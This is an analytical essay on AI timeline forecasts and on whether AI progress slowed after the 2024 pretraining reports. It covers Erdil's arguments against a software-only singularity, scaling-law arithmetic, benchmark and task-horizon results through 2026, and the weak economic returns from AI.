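Many short timelines rely on what forecasters call a software-only singularity, in which AI becomes very good at AI research before it can do most other jobs. It then improves its own software, which makes it a better researcher and lets it improve the software further, all on roughly the same stock of chips. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in the same month as Erdil's essay, centres on a process like this.

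Erdil doubted it for three reasons. He thought people underestimate how much messy detail a researcher's job involves besides writing code and thinking about results, so AI would not automate it much earlier than other remote work. He also thought researchers need ideas, data, and computing power for experiments. A laboratory with a million times as much thinking but the same number of chips would soon be waiting for its experiments to finish. Finally, many important software improvements seem to work only in very large models, so nobody could find or use them without more chips.

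"These arguments are not very strong", he wrote, and if they failed, he considered a software-only singularity about as likely as not. Overall, he put the chance at about 10% that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would speed up tenfold for at least a few months while the supply of chips no more than doubled.

He did expect AI to speed up economic growth enormously eventually. But he thought this would happen through the whole economy, with AI helping to build chip factories, power stations and everything else it needs. That acceleration can only begin after AI has taken over much of the world's work, so it can't make that happen sooner.

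Some of his critics accepted that AI research is no easier to automate than other jobs, but expected it to be automated first anyway, because AI companies will try it first and have more data and expertise about their own work than about anyone else's. Critics also argued that a company would put very fast, very capable systems where a shortage of skilled labour was the bottleneck, rather than spread its AI evenly over ordinary jobs.

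In an Epoch AI podcast released that March, Erdil had discussed a version of this objection with Matthew Barnett, a colleague with shorter timelines. They agreed that most of the value of AI would come from ordinary work and not from a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. Erdil used mathematics as an example, arguing that science needs it but probably has hundreds of other bottlenecks, so automating mathematics alone would not produce a flood of new technologies. This is a good reply to someone who thinks that AI mathematicians would transform the economy by themselves, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that AI researchers would soon build AI that could deal with the other bottlenecks too.

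By November 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, had gathered evidence on this by investigating how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. According to the blogger Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and that there was no bottleneck in sight that would stop it. The estimate of the speedup had a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would tell us most about Erdil's argument.

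A doubling is far short of the tenfold acceleration he gave a 10% chance, so the scenario he doubted has not happened. Still, METR's result should be uncomfortable for anyone who expected bottlenecks to take effect early. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than popular forecasts imply, because real work is messier than benchmarks. Erdil makes a very similar point about the researcher's job.

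### Moravec's paradox and the cost of running AI

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for computers, and vice versa. A cheap calculator beats any human at arithmetic, yet engineers have struggled for decades to build a robot that can tidy a kitchen. The usual explanation is that our ancestors needed to see, move and get by in a changing world, so natural selection improved these abilities over a very long time, but they had no need for long division.

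Erdil also argued on the podcast that if people differ enormously in a skill, evolution has probably not refined it much, and AI should be able to overtake us with relatively little effort. Computer chess needed about a 100,000-fold increase in computing power and software efficiency to go from a middling club player to a world champion. People's ability to digest food doesn't vary nearly that much. Skills such as following a plan and changing it when something goes wrong look unimpressive because nearly everyone has them, but they may be very hard to reproduce for the same reason.

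He thought AI in early 2025 fitted this pattern. In five years, models had gone from hopeless to excellent at competitive programming, but their progress at acting independently had been much slower. His favourite example was Anthropic's model Claude playing an old Pokémon game. Claude had read plenty of guides and could have told a stuck player how to get out of Mount Moon, an early cave, but it took about 72 hours to get out when it played the game itself.

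The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued the opposing case to Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that April. The two had just left Epoch AI to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel is an investor in the company. He said that reasoning had looked very difficult until developers achieved it with a small amount of extra training, and that acting independently might also require only a little more. He cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months, a rate at which it would be able to complete tasks of a month or a year by 2030.

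Erdil answered that complex reasoning was never a good guide to how hard everything else would be, since AI had been mastering examples of it, such as chess, for decades. AI had also shown long-term planning in the video game StarCraft, but only in that narrow setting. He expected AI to be able to book a flight by the end of 2025, but did not think this would matter much, because nobody's job consists only of booking flights and the hard part is combining many such tasks. Besiroglu added that reasoning looked easy to achieve only in hindsight, since a developer in 2015 would first have had to invent most of the following decade's technology.

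By Besiroglu's rough count, developers had increased the computing power behind the largest models by nine or ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) over about ten years, and a major new ability had appeared about once every three orders of magnitude. He thought that perhaps three or four more orders of magnitude were possible before AI took up a substantial share of the world's output. At the old rate, that would bring about one more major ability, and he listed several that were still missing. This is the closest that either of them came to the pretraining claim, but his point was that larger runs would become too expensive, and he did not say that they had stopped improving models.

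Erdil also drew on the paradox to estimate how much computing power AI would need. He estimated that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. This advantage shrinks as AI moves on to tasks that people are good at, and reasoning models were already using a lot of computing power on each answer. He therefore assumed that, to do all remote work, AI would at first need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people now doing it.

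He put a human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, which for eight billion people comes to a little under 10²⁵. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could manage about 4 × 10²¹, the equivalent of four million brains. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years. Suppose the world then spends $10 trillion a year on them:

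3 × 10²⁰ operations per dollar × 10¹³ dollars per year = 3 × 10³³ operations per year

A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is about 10²⁶ operations per second, or about ten times the total for all human brains. Erdil took this level as a reasonable default for when AI work would become more economically important than human work.

Erdil's arithmetic is correct, but it does not show why the answer should be 20 years. He chose the date and found that computing power would by then be ten times what he was looking for. If total computing power grows steadily from its 2024 level to 10²⁶, it passes that of all human brains combined after about 15 years, and most of those brains do not belong to remote workers. A tenfold error in his estimate for the brain would move the crossing by more than four years, earlier if the estimate is too high and later if it is too low. The tenfold margin allows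 for uncertainty about how efficient AI software will be, but it makes the calculation more a check that 20 years is plausible than a derivation of that figure.

One objection to Erdil's argument is that a company can train an AI worker once and then run millions of copies, and it can copy the best worker instead of the average one. Erdil had written about these advantages over human workers himself, but he replied that they already existed and had not yet raised AI revenue per chip. The world had a few million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, each of which can do roughly as many operations per second as his estimate for a brain. AI revenue was in the low tens of billions of dollars a year, or about $10,000 per chip, which is close to the world's average output per person. Revenue per chip had not risen since ChatGPT came out, even though the models had improved a great deal.

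### A median that fell from 40 years to 20

Erdil had given a much longer timeline 18 months earlier. In late 2023, he took part in a written discussion with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI and later led the work on *AI 2027*. Habryka, who moderated the discussion, reported in *AI Timelines* that their median estimates for when AI could replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of the time were 4 years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Erdil.

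Part of Erdil's reasoning at the time did depend on scaling. He gave a 50% chance that forecasting models based on computing power included most of what mattered, in which case he would roughly have agreed with Cotra. Otherwise, he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his timeline was much longer. He also doubted that AI would soon get much better at transfer learning, the ability to use what it has learned on one task to learn another quickly. He thought Kokotajlo left too little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that people habitually underestimate how long their plans will take, but that this is no reason to adjust a measured trend.

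On this reasoning, strong evidence that scaling had stopped working should have lengthened Erdil's timeline. The slowdown reports came out in November 2024, but his timeline got shorter.

| When | What Erdil was forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs | 40 years |
| March 2025 | AI able to do any job that people could do remotely | about 30 years |
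| April 2025 | full automation of remote work | about 20 years |

The 2023 question leaves out the last 1% of jobs and is about what AI could do, whereas full automation suggests that AI is actually doing the work. Both differences make the later question harder, so they can't explain why the answer came down. But the drop from 30 years to 20 in about a month suggests that we should not read much into the exact numbers. Patel got the same date as in the essay, around 2045, for "literally everything" that people can do remotely.

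Erdil explained some of the change on the podcast. He had expected progress in mathematics to take about twice as long as it did. More importantly, he had been too pessimistic about revenue. In 2023 he thought a leading laboratory might earn between $30 billion and $100 billion a year in ten years. By early 2025, he expected that much revenue around 2028 or 2029, and he no longer found OpenAI's own forecast of $100 billion by 2029 implausible. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps shortening his timeline should just shorten it all the way. Erdil said he had not updated often enough to conclude that he was biased.

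The long-timeline researcher with the most detailed case said that events in the months when the pretraining news came out had shown he was too pessimistic; he did not become more confident. He could still be right about 2045, but the reports of November 2024 would have had little to do with it.

He also expected economic change to take longer. On the podcast, he gave a median of about 35 years, or somewhere between 30 and 40, until growth in the United States or the world exceeds 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Barnett said 10 to 15 years. Even if a system as good as humans at everything already existed and ran as cheaply as a brain, Barnett was only 70% or 80% sure that growth would exceed 30% a year. AI that can do the work may therefore arrive many years before it changes the economy.

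### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have built their case on that gap. In their December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?*, written while the slowdown was in the news, they questioned how far anyone could trust the industry's claims about scaling. Altman and Sutskever both had a stake in the answer, so a reader who discounts insiders' optimism can't then treat their pessimism as proof.

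*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) attributes slow change to the time adoption takes. Developers can release a better model in a day, but a hospital or a law firm needs much longer to decide what to use it for, check that it works and reorganise the job around it. On this view, how fast the models improve matters less than either side of the scaling debate supposes. This is not strictly a forecast of when AGI will arrive, since a person could expect AGI in five years and still expect its effects to take decades.

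Narayanan defended the framework in July 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In the published version of the talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he readily accepted that AI was advancing "very rapidly" in software engineering and AI research. He rejected the progress claim, at least for those fields, but kept his view of the economy. He expected future jobs to be radically different, with people and AI working together, and advised his audience to build skills that complement AI instead of rushing to make money before their skills became worthless.

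Narayanan said the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example if AI begins to improve itself. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this exception may soon matter. An argument about adoption has little bearing on how fast AI improves inside the company that builds it, because the company doesn't have to persuade outside institutions such as hospitals to use it. Narayanan took the possibility seriously but denied that any milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

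## Whether AI progress slowed after the reports

In November 2024, Gary Marcus told TIME that AI had made some more progress since his first warnings, but "Now it seems like we are stuck." His claim covered AI progress as a whole as well as pretraining, and we can now check it against two more years of results. Several people disputed it at the time. Most of them accepted that pretraining was in some trouble but denied that this meant AI was stuck.

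### The replies of late 2024

Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, conceded the most. The day after the Reuters story, he agreed in The Obsolete Newsletter that the returns to larger pretraining runs were levelling off, having predicted in June that the next models would improve on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. But he did not think deep learning as a whole was hitting a wall, because o1 did better on hard problems without using a larger base model. OpenAI staff reportedly called o1's preview version "GPT-4o with reasoning", according to TIME. Lovely also quoted OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds had helped it as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

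Lovely's doubts were about how much computing further gains would require. OpenAI had published a chart of o1's scores with computing power on a logarithmic scale and scores on a linear one, so each equal gain required several times as much computing as the one before. OpenAI had also left the actual amounts of computing off the chart. Lovely expected AI to keep improving rather than hit a wall, but more slowly than in the previous dozen years.

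A report from SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, was much more combative. Dylan Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, compared the pessimists to people who judged computers by clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second. Clock speeds stopped rising much in the 2000s, and manufacturers put several processor cores on each chip instead. Anyone who watched only clock speed would have concluded that computers had stopped improving. Marcus had used Moore's law to argue that trends end, but the same history shows that an industry can find another way to make progress when a trend ends.

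But extra cores only help programs that can divide their work among them, and many can't. Reasoning training similarly works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and much of coding. Moving from pretraining to reasoning training could therefore bring rapid progress in some fields and very little in others.

Patel and colleagues mostly agreed with the pessimists about data. Like Sutskever, they thought the supply of data was not keeping up with computing power. They said developers had used up the textbooks and documentation, and most of the remaining text was lower quality. They expected the largest companies to get around the shortage with private data, video, and text written by other models.

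They also gave their own account of Claude 3.5 Opus, the unreleased Anthropic model that had disappointed Bloomberg's sources. They said, without naming a source, that Opus had improved as much as expected for its scale and that Anthropic kept it in-house to produce training data for the cheaper Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But in January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that no larger or more expensive model had been involved in training 3.5 Sonnet, which seems to rule out that use of Opus. Their account of Opus is no better supported than Bloomberg's.

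Jaime Sevilla's reply is harder to dismiss because it doesn't rely on inside information. He told TIME that another hundredfold increase in computing power, like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, would take up to a million graphics chips. The largest known cluster, Elon Musk's in Memphis, had 100,000. Orion's results could not show that a second jump of that size would disappoint, because nobody could attempt one yet. Still, needing a million chips for the next big step is a practical limit of some kind.

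In *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, published that December, Platformer's Casey Newton wrote that skeptics focused on what AI did worst while the people building it improved what it did best. Marcus had mocked GPT-2's arithmetic and GPT-3's solutions to everyday problems, and GPT-4 later got all of those prompts right. Newton quoted the blogger Scott Alexander, who had described a cycle in which a critic finds a trivial task that a model fails, a bigger model passes it, and the critic finds another.

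Marcus told Newton that models often learn the exact published examples and "miss slight variations". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus granted that parts of Newton's essay were right. But in a passage quoted in Mind Matters News' *Tech writer accuses AI skeptics of offering “phony comfort”* (2024), he wrote that models still had trouble with causality and with physical, psychological and mathematical reasoning, and that developers had not "remotely robustly solved" any of these problems.

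Marcus is right that a question loses most of its value as a test once he has published it. But "robustly solved" is also a poor test of whether progress has slowed. A model could go from failing nine variations in ten to failing one in ten and still not be robust. Measuring progress requires questions the developers have not seen and scores from several dates. Newton's other evidence, such as ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, shows that people wanted the product, but it is weak evidence about whether progress slowed.

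### What the scaling laws had promised

Diminishing returns were part of the scaling laws from the beginning. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a curve in which prediction error falls as a small power of computing power, with an exponent of about 0.05:

error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the error falls by about 11%. A hundred times the computing power reduces it by about 21%. To halve the error, a developer would need about a million times as much computing power.

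These percentages are hard to picture because the error is a logarithm. It measures how little probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. If a model starts with an error of 2, it gives the right piece a typical probability of e^(−2), or 13.5%.

| Computing power | Error | Typical probability of the right next piece |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| 10 times as much | 1.78 | 16.8% |
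| 100 times as much | 1.59 | 20.4% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the error by 0.22 and the second by 0.19. But the second uses ten times as much additional computing power, so each added unit lowers the error by about one-eleventh as much. The 2022 Chinchilla paper also added a floor to the formula, a level of error that no amount of training can get below, because some of what people write is unpredictable.

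This makes the November stories much less surprising. The formula gives a 21% fall in error for the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only 11% for the tenfold step to GPT-4.5. These figures are rough because both models also had other improvements. Marcus told TIME that companies were making predictions from the laws and "the systems are not meeting them," a stronger claim that none of the November reports showed to be true.

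However, the arithmetic does not show that the gains are worth their cost. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, notes that predictable results give developers the confidence to keep paying for larger runs, but customers pay for working code and correct answers. An 11% fall in error might bring a valuable new ability or nothing a customer would notice. Someone who thought that pretraining was no longer worth its cost by late 2024 could be right even if the scaling laws held perfectly. That claim is much easier to defend than the claim that the laws broke.

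### Larger pretraining runs since Orion

Marcus and Cal Newport both treated GPT-5 as the next test, but it probably wasn't a larger training run than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI could get larger gains sooner by giving a smaller model much more reasoning training. Epoch expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more computing power again.

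If Epoch is right, GPT-5's lukewarm reception isn't evidence about whether larger pretraining runs still work. OpenAI's decision to put its effort elsewhere is more informative, because the company knew more about the returns to pretraining than any outsider did. SemiAnalysis's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) similarly credited reinforcement learning for the rapid improvement of reasoning models. Pretraining seems to have become a worse investment than the alternative for a while, but that doesn't mean it stopped working.

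When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google DeepMind, posted that better pretraining and better post-training had both contributed to its improvement over Gemini 2.5. He said the difference between the two models was as big as any his team had seen, and that there were "no walls in sight". He did not say how much computing power or data either model had used. Google may have trained a larger model or found a better way to train one of the same size, and only gains from a larger model would count against the pretraining claim.

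OpenAI also went back to pretraining. In 2026, R&D World reported that the company had finished a new run codenamed Spud. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said it contained about two years' worth of research, which again suggests a better recipe as well as more scale. He also said pretraining still matters to a company that relies on reinforcement learning, because a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas and so learns faster in the later stages of training. If so, some of the apparent gains from reasoning training may come from better pretraining.

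The same article contrasts Brockman's remarks with Marcus's view that scaling has already begun to fade. But Marcus said this in an October 2025 lecture, before Gemini 3 and Spud. He again used Llama 4 and GPT-5 as examples, and GPT-5 is a weak example for the reason Epoch gave.

The pretraining claim got its most authoritative support in November 2026 from AI100, a Stanford project in which a panel of experts assesses the state of AI every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-person panel, which included Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. Constantin (2026) reported in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the panel thought scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years, but that new, high-quality data was now scarce and computing power for the leading models cost too much. The panel expected the next phase to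 depend on better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

This is close to what Marcus had predicted, but the panel did not regard the trouble with scaling as the end of rapid progress. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists the panel's main conclusions, the last of which is that the pace of the past five years was "unprecedented". The panel added that if the pace continued, the next five years would surprise people just as much. The past five years include ChatGPT and GPT-4, so "unprecedented" does not rule out a slowdown after 2024.

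Other evidence on data points the same way but is less conclusive. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that synthetic data, meaning text that models generate, was still not replacing real data in pretraining. That is disappointing for anyone who shared SemiAnalysis's hopes for it. Meanwhile, outside estimates of the computing power that companies use for training kept rising. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* highlights the survey's projections that developers could run out of good human-written text between 2026 and 2032, so the shortage could be here already or still be several years away.

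### Capability scores since April 2024

Judging whether AI as a whole slowed down is easier with one measure that covers several generations of models. Most benchmarks are useful only for a short time, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single scale that accounts for their difficulty, so it can compare models that did not all take the same tests.

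Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on this index began rising faster around April 2024. It has since grown by about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. Marcus first argued that language models had reached diminishing returns that same month. A later Epoch analysis, with data up to September 2026, found growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the faster pace has lasted.

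The table gives Epoch's scores for four leading models, with the average yearly gain since the model above.

| Model | Date | Score | Points per year since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | n/a |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

We should not read too much into the steady increase in the last column, because it depends on which models we pick, and a point at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of improvement as a point at the bottom. But it's very hard to find a slowdown here. Even GPT-5, which disappointed many people, was ahead of the old trend. The index covers only what benchmarks cover, so it's possible that AI improved faster at everything people test and more slowly at everything else, but that claim needs its own evidence.

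METR's task horizons also show no slowdown. METR records how long a task takes a skilled person, then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. That length was three and a half minutes for GPT-4, a little over three and a half hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months, still much faster than the old trend.

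In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, or only about a month of progress at these rates. A bigger problem is that the tasks are now too easy for the newest models. In May, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The horizons are good evidence against a slowdown up to early 2026 and nearly useless after that. They also set a low bar because they require only a 50% success rate, which few employers would accept.

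ARC-AGI is in some ways a fairer test of Marcus's argument. The ARC Prize Foundation designs its puzzles to be easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training data, and Marcus expects neural networks to fail on such unfamiliar problems. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples made of coloured grids. GPT-5 scored about 10% in August 2025, compared with 16% for Grok 4, and Marcus criticised GPT-5 for its score. In February 2026, Google reported a verified score of 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

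In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% at first, Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% in September. ARC Prize also tested Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and it scored 99.9%. The 63% score is the fair one to compare with other models' scores, but the gap shows how much a result can depend on software outside the model.

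Developers can prepare for such a test by training a model on similar games, even if the test games stay secret. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of general learning ability than it would have been before anyone knew the format. But a rise from almost nothing to 63% in about six months is still evidence that progress had not stalled, especially on a test built around the weakness that Marcus considers structural.

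The change in mathematics is even larger. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that can take mathematicians hours or days. When Patel and colleagues wrote in December 2024, the best model solved 2% of them. They claimed that Anthropic could see a way to reach 80% over the medium term. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and later solved the one problem that no AI had solved before.

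The two Tier 4 scores are not strictly comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems. The best model went from solving roughly two or three problems to roughly 42, and the corrections can account for only a small part of that increase.

### Flawed tests and unreliable models

The critics' most obvious reply is that benchmarks are unreliable, and some are. Stanford HAI wrote in its 2026 survey that AI capability "is not plateauing", citing a rise from 60% to near 100% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. But in February 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models had seen some of the test's problems during training, and that at least 59% of the 138 problems it audited had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

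Those faulty problems make up at least 16% of the 500, so a model that had never seen them should struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was at programming. A score near 100% would probably mean that the model had learned some of the expected answers, which makes such a score poor evidence for the survey's claim. Elsewhere in the survey, Stanford HAI acknowledged growing questions about benchmarks' reliability.

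Leaked questions inflate a model's score, but a wrong answer key usually lowers it. The errors in FrontierMath were therefore mostly a reason to distrust the low scores of 2025. The whole acceleration could be an illusion only if leaks became much more common after April 2024, including on tests with secret questions.

Another reply is that the models are still unreliable. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* gives several examples. The best model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. On a test of reproducing published astrophysics research, the best systems scored below 20%. On PaperArena, a test of research questions, the best system scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for a PhD-level expert.

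In February 2026, people also passed around a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to get there too. The company Opper asked 53 models, and 42 of them said to walk. Yubo Li and colleagues then studied the mistake in six open-source models and found that the short distance affected the answer between 8.7 and 38 times as strongly as the purpose of the trip. This fits Marcus's account very well, since the models seem to have followed a familiar pattern (short distances mean walking) and ignored the need to bring the car.

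However, 11 of the 53 models got it right, so the question does not expose a limit that all language models share. A single score also can't show that models have stopped improving at something. The clock result would support Marcus if models had also scored about 50% two years earlier, but it would be a sign of fast progress if they had scored 10%. To show that AI has hit a wall even in Marcus's narrower sense, critics would need to track specific dimensions on which it is stuck, which the usual collections of embarrassing errors don't do.

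### Weak economic returns

AI100's panel wrote that "AI is not yet paying its way". According to Constantin, the panel found no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, even though investment in data centres and chips had surpassed earlier booms. In McKinsey's August business survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies with over $1 billion in revenue that were expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, but the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. In October, *Top economist warns AI is giving 'zero financial payoff' to many firms* (Moore, 2026) reported one economist's view that most of corporate America was pulling back on AI spending.

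These results should worry investors and embarrass anyone who promised quick profits, but they may not show how fast AI is improving. A company's profit also depends on what AI costs, how the company uses it, and whether its competitors have it too. If they do, customers may get most of the benefit through lower prices. Many people also use AI without paying for it. Stanford HAI estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, up from $112 billion a year earlier, and that most of the tools were free or nearly free.

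Anthropic's economists used interviews to study why some uses of AI bring no benefit, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. They covered about 300 uses in 58 American companies. AI let people do more or better work in 55% of the cases, while in 19% the company had seen no tangible benefit yet. Interviewees most often complained about how much AI output people had to check, resistance from employees, and the need for expert review. In one company, employees still spent more than ten minutes checking each application, although two minutes was now enough.

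Anthropic concluded that the main obstacles were in how companies work, not in what AI can do. That supports Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's argument about slow adoption. But all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and Anthropic has an interest in blaming something other than its models. The most common complaint in the study can also support Marcus, because people wouldn't need to check so much output if they could trust it. The study doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the companies' habits and how much from the models' errors.

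Lovely wrote in 2024 that investment in AI companies would collapse if deep learning really were hitting a wall. It did not collapse, and The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion in 2025. This doesn't prove that models were progressing, since investors can be wrong for years. Share prices reflect what investors expect companies to earn, so Nvidia's large gains in 2025 and the fall in AI shares in November 2026 are both weak evidence of how quickly models were improving.

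### How far the two claims hold

The claim that AI progress slowed looks false. On nearly every measure that covers the period, AI improved at least as fast after November 2024 as before, and on Epoch's index and METR's tasks it improved considerably faster. The weaker claim that reliability and usefulness to ordinary businesses grew more slowly than test scores may still be true, but nobody has measured these over several years as carefully as Epoch and METR have measured performance on tests and tasks.

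The claim about pretraining is better supported, but less of it was new. Larger training runs bring smaller gains per dollar, as the 2020 scaling formula implied. Good new text has become scarce, and for at least one generation of models OpenAI seems to have found reasoning training a better use of its computing power. But there is still no public evidence that prediction error fell more slowly than the scaling laws predicted, and Google and OpenAI have since credited pretraining with some of their latest gains.

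Outsiders cannot work out how much pretraining contributed. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points ahead of GPT-5 on Epoch's index, and the difference could come from a larger pretraining run, better data, more reinforcement learning, more computation when answering, or any mixture of these. A fair test would compare models that differed only in the size of their pretraining run. The laboratories may well have done this, but they have not published the results.

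AI companies have also become more secretive. Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, dataset size or training time for several of their largest models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades companies on what they reveal, fell from an average of 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with low scores for data sources and computing power, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). Kaplan and his colleagues published their curves in 2020, so anyone could check them. If OpenAI published both the predicted and measured error for GPT-4.5, outsiders could see whether Chen was right that the model had met its target.

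## Whether the forecasts said in advance what a slowdown would look like

OpenAI had calculated a target for GPT-4.5 before the training run, so Mark Chen could say that the model had met it. Skeptics who said the model had proved them right likewise needed an earlier statement of what a slowdown would look like. Gary Marcus published several sets of predictions, and he and other skeptics also offered bets.

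A forecast is easy to check if it has a measure (such as the score on a named test), a threshold on that measure, a deadline and a probability. Without a threshold, both sides can claim that the same result supports them. Without a deadline, the forecaster can always say that the predicted event is still to come. And without probabilities, nobody can check whether the things a forecaster called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

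A forecast can be easy to check and still have nothing to do with the slowdown. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records a €10,000 bet that AI will not have killed everyone by the end of 2027. Nobody will dispute the result, but it will provide almost no evidence about pretraining. So a second test is whether the forecast would have come out differently if pretraining had kept its earlier returns. That would mean, roughly, that GPT-4's successor had improved on it as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

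The strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

chance of the result if pretraining slowed ÷ chance of the result if it did not

Suppose a critic predicts that models will still make things up next year, and this has a 99% chance of coming true in a slowdown and a 90% chance otherwise. If it comes true, someone who thought a slowdown was 50% likely should raise that to about 52%. If the two chances were 80% and 20%, they should raise it to 80%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a long run of correct predictions can provide little evidence of a slowdown.

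### The 2022 essay and the charts of April 2024

Marcus opened his Nautilus essay with a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of deep learning. Hinton told a conference in 2016 that people should "stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Marcus could criticize Hinton for this forecast in 2022 because Hinton had named a job and a number of years.

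Marcus made no such forecast of his own in the essay, naming neither a test on which models would stop improving nor a year when they would. His earlier paper, *Deep Learning*, had already said that the method "may well be approaching a wall", and that he had anticipated this in 2012. In April 2024 he wrote that the wall he had warned about in 2022 "may finally be approaching". Because he had been giving the same warning for twelve years, it would have come before a slowdown whenever one happened.

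Marcus later told Communications of the ACM that the 2022 essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". If so, only someone reaching AGI by scaling alone could refute its claim. Two more leaps as large as the one to GPT-4 would not have refuted it if the result still fell short of AGI. His remark that the scaling laws might stop holding is easier to test, because two such leaps would have made it look wrong, or at least premature.

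Two years later, Marcus came closer to a proper test in *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*. He was answering Ethan Mollick, a popular writer on AI, who had claimed that the capabilities of language models were doubling every 5 to 14 months. Marcus pointed out that the study behind this figure had measured efficiency, which can improve greatly without any gain in capability. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

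He then plotted some scores himself. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, he found huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one from GPT-4 to the new version of GPT-4 Turbo 13 months later. He recognized that a model can't go "from 85 to 115" when the maximum is 100, so he looked for a test with more room for improvement. He chose Connections, a New York Times puzzle in which players sort words into hidden groups. He guessed that bright people get 90% or more, and the models scored far below that. Scores on this test had also risen sharply with GPT-4 and only modestly afterwards.

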